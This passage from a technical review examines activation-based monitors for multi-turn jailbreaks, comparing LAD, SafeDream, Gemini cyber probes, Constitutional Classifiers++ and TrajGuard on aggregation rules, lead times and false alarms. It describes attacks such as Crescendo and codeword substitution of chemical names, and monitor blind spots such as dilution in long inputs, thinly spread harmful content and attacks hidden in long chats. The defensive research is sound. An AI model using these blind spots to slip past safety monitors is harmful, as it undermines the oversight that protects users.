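The drop may somewhat exaggerate the effect of length, because the six-turn comparison also changed which attacks were included. Only about 640 of roughly 5,240 successful attacks lasted six turns. The rest succeeded faster, and their trajectories may have been easier to recognize. *PsychoPass* recommends reporting results both with and without equal lengths and using the gap to measure the effect of length.

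#### Does LAD depend on length?

LAD originally had a sixth feature, the position of the turn in the conversation. Kulkarni removed it, and detection improved. But the remaining features still contain the same information, since path length divided by mean drift is the number of steps. In the example, 6 divided by 2 is 3, so the conversation is at turn 4. A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a cutoff, so it can't divide, but 300 trees together can approximate a ratio fairly well.

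An analysis of the earlier six-feature version suggests that turn position mattered. Kulkarni used a sparse autoencoder, which describes an activation as a combination of many simpler features, to break down the activations of Gemma 3 27B into 65,536 parts. He then measured how much each input contributed to the classifier. Turn position accounted for 4.60% of the total, while the largest contribution from any single part of the activation was 0.75%. The trajectory features together accounted for 6.1%, so about three quarters of their contribution came from turn position.

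In the same analysis, removing the 1,000 most important parts of the activation lowered accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. Kulkarni takes this as evidence that movement drives the detection. The result doesn't show this, because the more than 64,000 remaining parts could have supplied the same information, and removing parts at random had a similarly small effect. The high false positive rates of the five features alone also show that LAD needs the activation's contents.

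Kulkarni reports no test in which attacks and benign conversations had the same number of turns. He divides the real chats into three bands by length, and within each band LAD still flags attacks at a much higher rate than benign conversations, so length can't fully explain its performance. This doesn't show how much the movement features contribute, because the classifier also takes the activations as input. The most useful missing experiment would compare the snapshot probe with full LAD on conversations of equal length. If LAD's gain over the probe shrank from 17.6 points to two or three, most of the gain would have come from length.

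Another approach is to train the detector to rely less on conversation length. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) does this with CRA-Net, whose training penalizes internal features that reveal length. CRA-Net achieved an AUC of 0.993, compared with about 0.55 for simply using the score of the most suspicious turn. The penalty may not remove all reliance on length, so the detector still needs to be tested on conversations with equal numbers of turns.

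### How early does the alarm come?

Kulkarni measured lead time as the number of turns from the alarm to the first turn labeled adversarial, using the synthetic conversations, the only ones with pivoting labels. The original test conversations averaged 1.9 pivoting turns, and LAD raised an early alarm in only 22–26% of attacks. He then generated 329 more conversations with longer pivoting phases.

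| Model | Early alarms, original | Mean lead, original | Early alarms, longer pivoting | Mean lead, longer pivoting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | 0.18 turns | 66% | 1.25 turns |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 26% | 0.31 turns | 77% | 1.50 turns |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 26% | 0.22 turns | 80% | 1.64 turns |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22% | 0.13 turns | 83% | 1.56 turns |

The steering turns apparently change the activations in a way that the classifier can detect, because false alarms alone can't explain the early detections. A false alarm on an attack's harmless opening would count as an early detection, but LAD flagged only 3.5% of benign synthetic conversations, far below even the 22% in the original test.

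Most of the pivoting phase has still passed by the time the alarm comes. The longer phases averaged 6.7 turns, and the mean lead was at most 1.64 turns. The gap may be smaller than these figures suggest, because some of the 6.7 turns may be assistant replies. In the published example, only three of the six pivoting turns are user messages. But even if only half of the pivoting turns came from the user, the average alarm came after more than half of the steering.

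Lead time also varied with the type of attack. On Llama 3.1 70B, using the original conversations, LAD raised an early alarm in 44% of gradual escalations, with a mean lead of 0.7 turns. For attacks that exploit the assistant's tools, it did so in 15%, with a mean lead of −0.3 turns, so the average alarm came after the first adversarial turn. Kulkarni suggests that individual tool requests look too much like normal use.

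The average lead time is only 0.13 to 0.31 turns, so moving the label for the first adversarial turn by one message can easily change it. In one published conversation, the first message labeled adversarial is the assistant's refusal to help, and the user's first adversarial message comes after it.

#### Counting to the request or to the harmful reply

In *SafeDream*, Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026) also read activations at each turn, but they measure lead time from the first alarm to the first reply that at least two of three safety classifiers judge harmful. On three sets of multi-turn attacks, using Qwen2.5-7B, their detector's average lead was between 1.06 and 1.20 turns, with false positive rates of 6.6–8.0%. Five safety filters that judged each turn separately had average leads between −0.07 and −0.89 turns, so on average their alarms came after the harmful reply.

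These numbers can't be compared directly with LAD's. Suppose a user first makes a harmful request at turn 8, the model refuses, and it finally complies at turn 10. For an alarm at turn 7, Kulkarni would count a lead of one turn, up to the request, while Yan and colleagues would count three, up to the harmful reply. Counting to the reply gives a longer lead whenever the model refuses at first, even if the detector is no better.

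The reply is the more practical endpoint for preventing harm, because a request that the model refuses has not yet produced anything dangerous. The timing of this endpoint also depends on the model, so the same detector could have a shorter lead on a model that complies sooner.

An alarm at the turn of the harmful request, a lead of zero, can still block the harmful reply because both detectors run on the user's message before the model answers it. An earlier alarm matters more when the preceding replies already contain useful pieces of the harmful content, as they often do in a Crescendo attack.

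## How should risk be added up over many turns or tokens?

LAD gives its classifier the path length of a conversation, a sum that can only grow. Other detectors compute a risk score for each turn or token and then combine the scores. Depending on the rule for combining them, a detector can find a single harmful sentence in a long document but overlook a conversation that is slightly suspicious at every turn, or do the reverse.

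### Five ways to combine scores

In this table, z<sub>t</sub> is the score at turn or token t, n is the number of scores, and a higher score means more risk.

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Mean | (z<sub>1</sub> + … + z<sub>n</sub>) / n |
| Maximum | max<sub>t</sub> z<sub>t</sub> |
| Rolling window of w scores | max<sub>t</sub> (z<sub>t−w+1</sub> + … + z<sub>t</sub>) / w |
| Exponential moving average (EMA) | E<sub>t</sub> = αz<sub>t</sub> + (1 − α)E<sub>t−1</sub> |
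| Cumulative sum (CUSUM) | G<sub>t</sub> = max(0, G<sub>t−1</sub> + z<sub>t</sub> − κ) |

The EMA is a running average in which older scores count for less. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the newest score. The CUSUM, which comes from industrial quality control, adds up how far the scores lie above a baseline κ. Scores below the baseline reduce the sum, but the sum never falls below zero. With either rule, the detector raises an alarm when the running value passes a threshold.

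The mean dilutes a short harmful passage the most. Suppose a 5,000-token prompt contains a harmful passage of 50 tokens that each score 5, and the other 4,950 tokens each score −1. The mean is −0.94, barely above the −1 of a prompt with no harmful passage. The maximum is 5, and so is the highest average over a rolling window of 10 tokens, because the window fits inside the passage. An EMA with α = 0.5 climbs from −1 to 4.6 within the first four harmful tokens.

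Taking a maximum causes more false alarms on longer inputs, because every extra token or window gives a benign input another chance to score high by accident. If each window has a 0.01% chance of a false alarm and the windows are independent, a document with 10,000 windows has about a 63% chance of at least one. To bring that down to 1%, the developer would have to raise the threshold until each window had a one-in-a-million chance, and the detector would then miss more attacks. Real windows overlap, so the false-alarm rate is lower than this, but it still grows with length.

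A gradual attack may never produce one very high score. The next table compares two eight-turn conversations, one with a single spike and one with a weak but steady signal. For the two running rules, it gives the highest value reached.

| Rule | Spike: 0, 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, 0, 0 | Steady: 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Maximum | 6 | 1 |
| Rolling window, 3 turns | 2 | 1 |
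| EMA, α = 0.5 | 3 | 0.98 |
| CUSUM, κ = 0.5 | 5.5 | 3 |

If the steady signal continued for another six turns, the CUSUM would rise from 3 to 6, while the other four rules would never exceed 1. This makes the CUSUM the most natural of the five for detecting gradual attacks, as long as ordinary conversations stay below the baseline.

### SafeDream: a running sum over turns

Yan and colleagues' detector, SafeDream, applies a CUSUM to one risk score per user message. It runs the conversation so far, including the earlier replies, through Qwen2.5-7B and takes the activation from layer 19 before the model writes its next reply. Projecting this activation onto five directions linked to refusal gives five numbers, and a small network extracts another 64 from the same activation. A second small network turns these 69 numbers into a risk r<sub>t</sub> between 0 and 1.

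Yan and colleagues trained the risk score to predict what share of three safety classifiers would call the next reply harmful. The score comes from a snapshot probe, which uses the activation at one turn, and the detector combines evidence from different turns only afterward.

SafeDream converts each risk to log-odds, Λ<sub>t</sub> = log(r<sub>t</sub> / (1 − r<sub>t</sub>)), which are 0 at a risk of 0.5 and negative below it. It then updates the sum and raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold A:

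G<sub>t</sub> = max(0, G<sub>t−1</sub> + Λ<sub>t</sub> − κ)

As an illustration, take a baseline of −2, which corresponds to a risk of about 12%, and a threshold of 5.

| Turn | Risk | Log-odds | Amount above baseline | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −1.39 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.3 | −0.85 | 1.15 | 1.77 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.41 | 1.59 | 3.36 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 5.36 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.41 | 2.41 | 7.77 |

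A detector that flags any single turn above 0.7 would never raise an alarm here, but the CUSUM raises one at turn four. The CUSUM can also react to a single turn, since a risk of 0.99 adds 6.6. A turn with a risk of 0.01 subtracts 2.6, so two such harmless turns after turn three would bring the sum back to zero.

#### Simulated futures

When the sum is close to but below the threshold, SafeDream uses a transformer with 1.2 million parameters to predict how the 69 numbers would change over the next three turns. It makes eight predictions with user messages sampled from known attacks and eight with messages from benign conversations. If the sum ends up much higher after the attack messages than after the benign ones, SafeDream raises the alarm early. Yan and colleagues call this "contrastive imagination".

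The sampled messages can be unrelated to the conversation, so the comparison measures how easily an attack could push the model further from its current state. It gives little evidence of what this user intends to do next.

#### Long benign conversations can drift into an alarm

Yan and colleagues define the baseline κ as the average log-odds in benign conversations, and they say this keeps the sum near zero in them. That is unlikely to hold for long benign conversations, because the rule stops the sum from going below zero but doesn't stop it from rising. Even if scores vary around the baseline so that steps up and down cancel out on average, the sum tends to grow roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of turns.

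Suppose the log-odds in a benign conversation are independent across turns and normally distributed with mean κ and standard deviation 1, and the threshold is 5. By standard results for the CUSUM, the first false alarm would then come at about turn 38 on average. Raising the baseline by 0.5 would delay it to beyond turn 900, but it would also delay the detection of attacks. The attack in the table would pass the threshold at turn five instead of turn four.

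Engineers usually set the CUSUM's baseline between the normal average and the level they want to detect. Yan and colleagues cite a proof that the CUSUM detects a change as quickly as possible for a given rate of false alarms. The proof assumes independent scores with known distributions before and after the change, but turns in a conversation are not independent, and nobody knows in advance how an attacker's scores will be distributed.

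The published tests would hardly reveal the problem, since none is reported on long benign chats. The attacks in XGuard-Train, the main dataset, average about five turns, and the benign conversations were matched to roughly the same length.

#### How well did it work?

SafeDream caught between 88.7% and 91.8% of attacks across the three sets, with AUCs of 0.908 to 0.915. The best of the five safety filters that judged each turn separately had an AUC of 0.818. TARS, a method that retrains the model to reason about safety, came closer. Yan and colleagues counted any refusal from TARS as an alarm, and it had an AUC of 0.895 on XGuard-Train, compared with 0.908 for SafeDream.

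The benign conversations were probably easier to classify than real ones. GPT-4o wrote one on the same topic as each attack, so the detector couldn't rely on topic alone. However, Yan and colleagues regenerated any conversation in which one of the three safety classifiers flagged a turn. This removed many of the borderline conversations most likely to cause false alarms. The attacks also came from different authors than the benign conversations, so writing style could help the detector.

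The average lead of about one turn depends on counting a reply as harmful only when at least two of the three classifiers label it harmful. On XGuard-Train, where conversations average about five turns, the lead under this rule is 1.11 turns. It rises to 1.54 if all three classifiers must agree and falls to −1.53 if one is enough, which means the average alarm came about a turn and a half after the first reply that any classifier labeled harmful.

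Yan and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time.

| Version | Attacks caught | False positive rate | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SafeDream | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.11 turns |
| Without the CUSUM | 93.8% | 13.8% | 1.49 turns |
| Without simulated futures | 75.4% | 10.2% | 0.53 turns |
| With simulated attacks only | 86.2% | 25.6% | 1.01 turns |

They conclude that the CUSUM suppresses false alarms. But the version without it also caught more attacks and caught them earlier, as a lower threshold would. Comparing the two versions at the same false positive rate would show whether the CUSUM does anything a higher threshold could not.

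The row for simulated futures is harder to explain, because removing them raised the false positive rate from 7.9% to 10.2%. In SafeDream's decision rule, simulation can only add alarms, so removing it should have lowered the rate if nothing else changed. The risk scores or the thresholds must therefore have changed too. Yan and colleagues also use simulated conversations to train the risk score, and part of the improvement may come from that training.

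In a further test, shuffling the turns lowered the AUC from 0.908 to 0.633, which supports the idea that their order matters. But shuffled conversations are also unlike anything in the training data. Shuffling also lowered the AUC of a simpler model that treats each turn independently, from 0.517 to 0.410, though it should have had no effect if that model really ignores order.

### Finding one request in a million tokens

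A company that serves a model to the public has to score very long inputs as well as long conversations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash at every token of the input.

Training on very long inputs raised the cost 22-fold, so the researchers trained most of the probes on short inputs and tested whether they also worked on long ones. The long benign inputs contained public code repositories and averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the long attacks, a harmful request came before, after or between such repositories.

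#### Why attention pooling also fails

A mean over that many tokens hides a short request almost completely, as the dilution example suggests. Attention pooling should do better because it gives more weight to the tokens that matter. Each token's activation x<sub>j</sub> first passes through a small network, which produces y<sub>j</sub>. For each of several "heads", the probe learns one vector q that sets the weights and another vector v that sets the scores:

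score = Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(q·y<sub>j</sub>)(v·y<sub>j</sub>) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(q·y<sub>j</sub>)

The probe then adds up the scores of its heads. The weights within a head must sum to 1, so harmless tokens still get some of the weight. Suppose each of 50 harmful tokens gets 1,000 times the weight of a harmless one. The harmful tokens receive 91% of the total weight when there are 4,950 harmless tokens, but only 5% when there are 900,000. If harmful tokens score 5 and harmless ones −1, the head's score drops from about 4.5 to −0.7.

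Kramár and colleagues propose two alternatives. MultiMax drops the weights and lets each head h pick its highest-scoring token:

score = Σ<sub>h</sub> max<sub>j</sub> (v<sub>h</sub>·y<sub>j</sub>)

Rolling-mean attention computes a weighted average within each window of 10 tokens and takes the highest average. A harmful token therefore shares weight with at most nine others, however long the input is. A single unusual token also has less effect than it would with MultiMax, because the window averages it with its neighbors.

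#### Error rates

| Method | False positives, long inputs | Missed attacks, long inputs | False positives, multi-turn | Missed attacks, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 0.5% | 99.1% | 8.2% | 63.3% |
| Attention | 0.0% | 87.9% | 3.3% | 35.9% |
| Linear probe, highest EMA | 13.6% | 1.7% | 75.4% | 5.4% |
| MultiMax | 7.8% | 0.4% | 3.3% | 30.5% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 82.1% | 0.0% | 9.8% | 20.9% |
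| Rolling-mean attention | 1.2% | 3.0% | 11.5% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 0.7% | 6.1% | 19.7% | 13.5% |

The results on long inputs closely match the arithmetic. The mean missed nearly every attack. Kramár and colleagues write that attention pooling "suffers from overtriggering" on long inputs, but in these results it had no false positives and missed 88% of attacks. The two MultiMax probes caught almost every attack but also flagged benign inputs, and the version with 20 heads flagged most of the long ones. Rolling-mean attention had the best balance between missed attacks and false positives, and Kramár and colleagues chose it for their further experiments.

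These figures also depend on how they set the thresholds and chose the probes. They counted a false positive on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, because attacks are rare, and they kept the best of 100 training runs for each type of probe.

#### Multi-turn attacks remained difficult

The same probe missed 3.0% of long attacks but 26.3% of multi-turn attacks. The multi-turn attacks were synthetic conversations that began with ordinary or ambiguous questions about cybersecurity and became openly malicious, so they are probably easier to detect than a Crescendo attack that never becomes openly malicious. The training data contained only 41 multi-turn attacks, which may explain part of the gap.

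Another reason may be that a window of 10 tokens can't add up evidence from different turns. If turns two and six are each slightly suspicious, the maximum keeps only the more suspicious one. Earlier turns can still affect the score because the activations at turn six reflect them, but the rule treats the conversation as one long text and scores it by its most suspicious passage. Kramár and colleagues did not test a running sum such as CUSUM.

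The multi-turn false positive rates are very uncertain. All are multiples of 1/61, which suggests that the test used only 61 benign conversations. The 11.5% rate for rolling-mean attention would then represent seven conversations, and the true rate could easily be half or nearly twice that percentage.

Their long-input test also differs from a many-shot jailbreak, which contains harmful text from beginning to end rather than one harmful request hidden in harmless code. Dilution should therefore be less of a problem for many-shot jailbreaks. Taking the maximum may work well on them, but it could also flag a moderation team's list of abusive messages.

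#### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

A probe takes very little compute to run because the model has already computed the activations. Kramár and colleagues therefore combine a probe with a language model in a cascade that uses two thresholds. The system accepts inputs whose probe score is below the lower threshold and flags those whose score is above the upper one. It sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which decides.

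On their weighted measure of error, the cascade did better than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, although the error bars overlap, and it cost about one-fiftieth as much. They give the share of inputs sent to the language model as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The lower number fits the reported cost better, unless the inputs sent on were unusually short.

A cascade helps with gradual attacks only if the probe gives them scores uncertain enough to send them to the language model. The language model missed half as many multi-turn attacks as the probe did, but it never runs on conversations that the probe scores as clearly safe. The developer could lower the first threshold to catch more of these attacks, but the language model would then have to run on more conversations.

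The work contributed to probes that Google now uses in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues note that their methods do not greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defense.

### Smoothing scores over a reply

Kramár and colleagues examined only the input. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, describes a system that also monitors the reply as the model writes it. The system looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

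An earlier version had one classifier for prompts and another for replies, and attackers exploited the fact that neither saw both. For example, they told the model to replace the names of chemicals with harmless words, so the reply looked innocent on its own. The new "exchange classifier" reads the reply together with the conversation that led to it. In tests by paid red teamers, the old design had 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts and the exchange classifier had two in 226,000, about half the rate. A serious vulnerability was an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

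#### Training a probe to wait for the harmful part

The exchange classifier is a language model and therefore expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues added a linear probe on the activations of the model that writes the reply. It uses all layers at once. During training, they average the probe's score z over the latest 16 tokens:

z̄<sub>t</sub> = (z<sub>t</sub> + z<sub>t−1</sub> + … + z<sub>t−15</sub>) / 16

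When running the probe, they replace this window with an exponential moving average (EMA), which stores only one number from token to token. Either way, the probe's score doesn't rise much unless several suspicious tokens appear close together.

The labels in the training data apply to whole exchanges, which creates a problem for a score computed at every token. A harmful exchange may start with several harmless paragraphs, and ordinary training would teach the probe to treat those as suspicious too. Kulkarni avoided the same problem in LAD by labeling each turn, whereas Cunningham and colleagues keep the exchange labels and weight the errors instead:

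w<sub>t</sub> = exp(z̄<sub>t</sub>) / Σ<sub>s</sub> exp(z̄<sub>s</sub>)

A token with a smoothed score of 3 gets about 400 times the weight of one with a score of −3. The probe can therefore score the harmless opening of an attack low with almost no penalty, as long as it scores the harmful part high. In a benign exchange, the same weights put nearly all of the penalty on the highest score, where a false alarm would occur.

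About 1.4% of roughly 7,000 jailbreak attempts succeeded against the probe when its threshold was set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. A separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 had a similar result. Removing either the smoothing or the weighting made the probe worse. A window of around 16 tokens worked best. Shorter and much longer windows let more attacks through, which is consistent with short windows reacting to noise and long ones diluting the signal.

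#### The complete system

In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the Haiku classifier. The system then combines their scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. The combination works better than either alone because the probe's and classifier's errors overlap less than those of two language-model classifiers.

Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025 without letting it block anything. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05% of queries. It used about one-fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier. In about 1,700 hours of red teaming and 198,000 attempts, attackers found one serious vulnerability. This was the lowest rate of any version tested, but the exchange classifier had only two, so the difference could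 be due to chance.

Counted per conversation, the refusal rate would be higher. If refusals were independent, about 1% of benign 20-turn conversations would contain at least one.

The results also don't show how well the system handles gradual attacks, because Cunningham and colleagues don't report single-turn and multi-turn attempts separately. Reading each reply in its full context should help against Crescendo, but the EMA does little to connect turns because it covers only a short stretch of text. As in the Gemini probes, earlier turns count mainly through their effect on the current activations.

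### TrajGuard: drift within a reply

*TrajGuard* also smooths a score over the reply, but needs no training on labeled replies. It measures distances to benign and harmful reference regions, which it builds from 8,000 and 10,000 instructions respectively.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation is from the center of a region, relative to how widely the region spreads in that direction. In a one-dimensional example, suppose the benign region has its center at 0 and a spread of 2, while the harmful region has its center at 7 and a spread of 1. An activation at 4 is two spreads from the benign center and three from the harmful one. At 6, it is three spreads from the benign center and only one from the harmful one. The score for a token is the difference between the two distances:

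r<sub>t</sub> = d<sub>benign</sub> − d<sub>harmful</sub>

It rises from −1 to 2 in this example, as the activation moves toward the harmful region.

The detector computes this score in eight layers and, within each layer, averages it over the latest eight tokens after removing extreme values. It then averages the results across layers and applies an EMA that gives the newest value a weight of 0.2. If the EMA stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, generation pauses and a judge reads the prompt and the partial reply. By default, the judge is the model that wrote the reply, instructed to answer "safe" or "unsafe". If the answer is "safe", the detector resets the score to zero and the reply continues.

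The threshold is the 99.5th percentile of scores from benign replies. *TrajGuard* says this targets a false positive rate of at most 0.5%, but a reply has many tokens, and each is another chance to cross the threshold. The detector called the judge 0.06 times per query on a set of ordinary instructions and 0.47 times on XSTest, the set of harmless prompts that look harmful. The judge must therefore provide almost all of the protection against false alarms on XSTest.

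#### Results on ActorAttack and in-context attacks

Two of the twelve attacks tested, ActorAttack and the in-context attack, are relevant to gradual and many-shot jailbreaks. The in-context attack works like a many-shot jailbreak but uses only a few examples. The table gives the share of 100 harmful requests for which each attack succeeded.

| Model | ActorAttack, no defense | ActorAttack, with *TrajGuard* | In-context, no defense | In-context, with *TrajGuard* |
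|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 68% | 5% | 34% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79% | 9% | 41% | 1% |
| Mistral-7B | 82% | 14% | 69% | 11% |
| Vicuna-7B | 85% | 7% | 76% | 0% |

*TrajGuard* did better against ActorAttack than the other defenses in the test. Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier, let 19–21% of the attacks through. But Qwen3Guard checked only prompts, while the judge in *TrajGuard* could read part of the reply, which is a clear advantage against ActorAttack.

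Stopping the in-context attack did not require a trajectory. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard both reduced its success rate to zero on all four models by checking the prompt, which openly contains harmful examples.

#### How much does the trajectory contribute?

An experiment on Vicuna-7B tested the trajectory detector and the judge separately. The trajectory detector alone raised the false positive rate by 18.4 percentage points over having no defense. The judge alone, reading the reply every 40 tokens, raised it by 1.0 points, the same as the full system. The judge alone added about 750 milliseconds per reply, and the full system added about 190.

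These numbers show that the trajectory makes the defense faster, but not whether it stops more attacks, because the experiment reports no attack success rates. A judge that reads every reply at regular intervals might block at least as many attacks as the full system.

Another experiment gives some indirect evidence that the trajectory score detects attacks. It replaced the default judge with a version of Qwen3Guard trained on examples of two difficult attacks. With the new judge, the success rate of one of these, a nested role-play attack, fell from 16% to zero on Vicuna-7B. The judge runs only after the trajectory score raises an alarm, so the score must have flagged the attacks that the default judge missed.

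Requiring three tokens in a row instead of one reduces false positives but lets more attacks succeed. With a single token, attacks on Vicuna-7B succeeded 2% of the time and the false positive rate rose by 8.9 points. With three, the figures were 5% and 1.5 points, and with five they were 10% and 0.8 points.

*TrajGuard* (Findings of ACL, July 2026) describes a score that starts from zero at the beginning of each reply. The score can catch a reply that becomes harmful partway through, but it doesn't add up small amounts of risk over several replies. A Crescendo attack that spreads the harmful content thinly enough could therefore keep each reply below the threshold.

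## Do trajectory scores hold up on real conversations, other models and adaptive attackers?

LAD gets its best results on test conversations written by the same language model that wrote its training conversations. Kulkarni trained one version only on these synthetic conversations and tested it on real chats from LMSYS-Chat-1M, where it flagged 99.1% of the benign ones. Adding real chats to the training data removed most of these false alarms, but the new version caught only a little over half of the LMSYS attacks. Nobody seems to have tested LAD against an attacker who rewrites prompts to avoid detection.

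### From synthetic conversations to real chats

The detector flags 99.1% of benign chats, probably partly because its training data contained so little ordinary conversation. The data had about 240 benign conversations, and the model that wrote them had instructions to choose subjects that someone could mistake for an attack. LMSYS conversations cover a much wider range of subjects.

Length may also have contributed. Kulkarni kept only LMSYS chats with at least seven user turns, while one of his published instructions for synthetic attacks asks for 10 to 14 messages, about half of them from the user. Many of the real chats would therefore have had longer paths than the benign conversations in the training data.

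Kulkarni then trained LAD on 2,625 conversations, of which 1,125 were synthetic, 1,200 came from LMSYS and 300 came from SafeDialBench. He tested it on 1,797 other conversations from the same three sources. The "mixed" columns below combine all three.

| Model | Mixed, attacks caught | Mixed, false positives | Synthetic attacks caught | LMSYS attacks caught | LMSYS false positives | SafeDialBench attacks caught |
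|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.3% | 4.0% | 89.2% | 58.3% | 6.9% | 99.5% |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 87.7% | 2.8% | 93.9% | 56.1% | 4.9% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 89.4% | 2.4% | 95.5% | 55.3% | 5.4% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 87.3% | 2.9% | 94.3% | 52.3% | 4.9% | 99.5% |

The best mixed result, 89.4% detection with 2.4% false positives, is weak evidence of how well the detector works on real users' chats. Of the 963 attacks in the mixed test set, 597 are synthetic, 200 come from SafeDialBench and only 166 are real chats from LMSYS. The same detector would have had a lower detection rate on a test set with more real chats.

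The false positive rates are also inconsistent. On Qwen, a 5.4% rate on the 634 benign LMSYS chats means about 34 false positives. Those alone are 4.1% of all 834 benign conversations in the mixed set, so the overall rate can't be 2.4%. The other three models have the same problem. The rates for the separate sources imply mixed rates of 4.0–5.4%, rather than the reported 2.4–4.0%, so the two sets of figures probably come from different versions of the classifier.

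Kulkarni's abstract reports LMSYS detection of 47–71%, but his table of results by source shows 52–58%. He doesn't explain the difference. The wider range may include other training mixtures or the version of LAD that compresses the activations. Even at 71% detection, LAD misses 29% of the LMSYS attacks.

He also reports that false positives on real chats fall below 1% once those chats make up a quarter of the training data, but he doesn't report the corresponding detection rate. With 1,125 synthetic conversations, a quarter would mean 375 labeled real chats. His deployment guide suggests that about 20 may be enough to adapt the detector to a new service, but none of these results support that suggestion.

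#### Long chats are the hardest

The next table divides the LMSYS results by length, with ranges across the four models.

| Turns | Attacks caught | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 53–58% | 4.6–5.7% |
| 11–20 | 55–66% | 3.9–6.1% |
| 21 or more | 31–42% | 0–2.9% |

LAD flagged the longest chats least often, whether or not they were attacks, even though longer chats have more chances to trigger an alarm. Kulkarni suggests that long benign conversations accumulate noise, which makes the drift in an attack stand out less. The classifier may also have learned from many long benign chats in training that a long path is normal for them. If so, a lower threshold for long chats might catch some of the missed attacks but also cause more false alarms.

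The three bands contain only 166 attacks in total, so the longest band probably has few and its detection rate is uncertain. If the drop is real, it is a serious weakness for a detector of gradual attacks, because an attacker could hide an attack in a long, otherwise ordinary conversation.

#### Weaker drift, or different labels?

Activations moved less in the LMSYS attacks than in the synthetic ones. Drift was 1.3 to 1.9 times its benign level, compared with spikes of 2 to 14 times in the synthetic attacks. Kulkarni thinks this is because LMSYS users in 2023 mostly made opportunistic attempts, without the planned phases of a structured attack. He expects structured attacks to become more common, which would make the synthetic results more relevant. He may be right, but a language model wrote his structured attacks from a template, and real ones may look different.

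The labels are another possible explanation. On LMSYS, an "attack" is any conversation in which OpenAI's moderation tool flagged at least one message. A user who asks for a violent scene in a story may trigger the tool without attacking the model, and there is no reason to expect unusual drift in such a chat. All four models missed the same 32 LMSYS attacks, 19% of the total. Kulkarni thinks these are kinds of attack that his training data lacks, but some may not be attacks.

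The opposite error is also likely, because a gradual attack in which every message looks harmless would count as a false alarm if LAD caught it. The LMSYS figures therefore measure agreement with a per-message filter, although LAD is meant to find attacks that such filters miss. Having people read a few hundred of these chats in full would show how much the labels affect the figures. Kulkarni's check with three language models covered only the synthetic conversations.

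### Does the probe learn which dataset a chat came from?

Kulkarni also removed one source at a time from the training data and tested LAD on the source he had removed.

| Source left out of training | Attacks caught in that source | False positives in that source |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 18–55% | 12–48% |
| LMSYS | 100% | 100% |
| SafeDialBench | 0% | No benign conversations |

He concludes that each source contains a distinct kind of attack and that the training data needs all three. But the classifier could also have achieved some of these results by recognizing which source a conversation came from, which works when most conversations from that source have the same label.

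The SafeDialBench result fits this explanation well. All of its conversations are attacks. Without them, the training data consists of synthetic conversations, most of which are attacks, and LMSYS chats, 79% of which are benign. A classifier that had learned to treat anything unlike the synthetic data as probably benign would miss every SafeDialBench attack. If SafeDialBench were included in training, the classifier could learn to label anything in that style as an attack, and detection would jump to 100%.

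Unfamiliar attack strategies could lower the detection rate too, but a rate of exactly zero on all four models is suspicious. The fully trained LAD flags about 5% of benign LMSYS chats, and at that rate it would have flagged about ten of the 200 SafeDialBench attacks by chance.

Leaving LMSYS out of training has the opposite effect. Every remaining training conversation that doesn't read like the synthetic data is then an attack, so a detector using the shortcut would flag all LMSYS chats. But the shortcut isn't needed to explain this result, because the version trained only on synthetic data, without any SafeDialBench attacks, had already flagged 99.1% of the benign chats.

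LAD can't only be recognizing the source, because it separates attacks from benign conversations within both the synthetic data and LMSYS. Dropping SafeDialBench from the mixed test would lower the detection rate for Qwen only from about 89% to 87%. But the near-perfect result on SafeDialBench can't be trusted, since a detector that flagged everything in that style would do equally well. Testing LAD on harmless conversations in the same style would show whether it is detecting the attacks or just the style.

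#### Evidence from single prompts

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured this problem for probes on single prompts. Like LAD, the probes use the activation at the last token of the user's message, but they don't use a trajectory. Fomin collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, and 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn for testing. Across four models, the AUC dropped by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

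A classifier that Fomin trained on the activations could also identify which dataset a prompt came from, with 89.1% accuracy. In 11 of the 17 datasets used for the held-out tests, all the prompts have the same label, so identifying the dataset is enough to predict the label.

Accuracy still dropped by 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both harmful and benign prompts when the probe had not trained on them, so datasets with only one label don't fully explain the drop. Fomin also identified 14 features that seemed to act as shortcuts, but removing them changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, so Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the drop.

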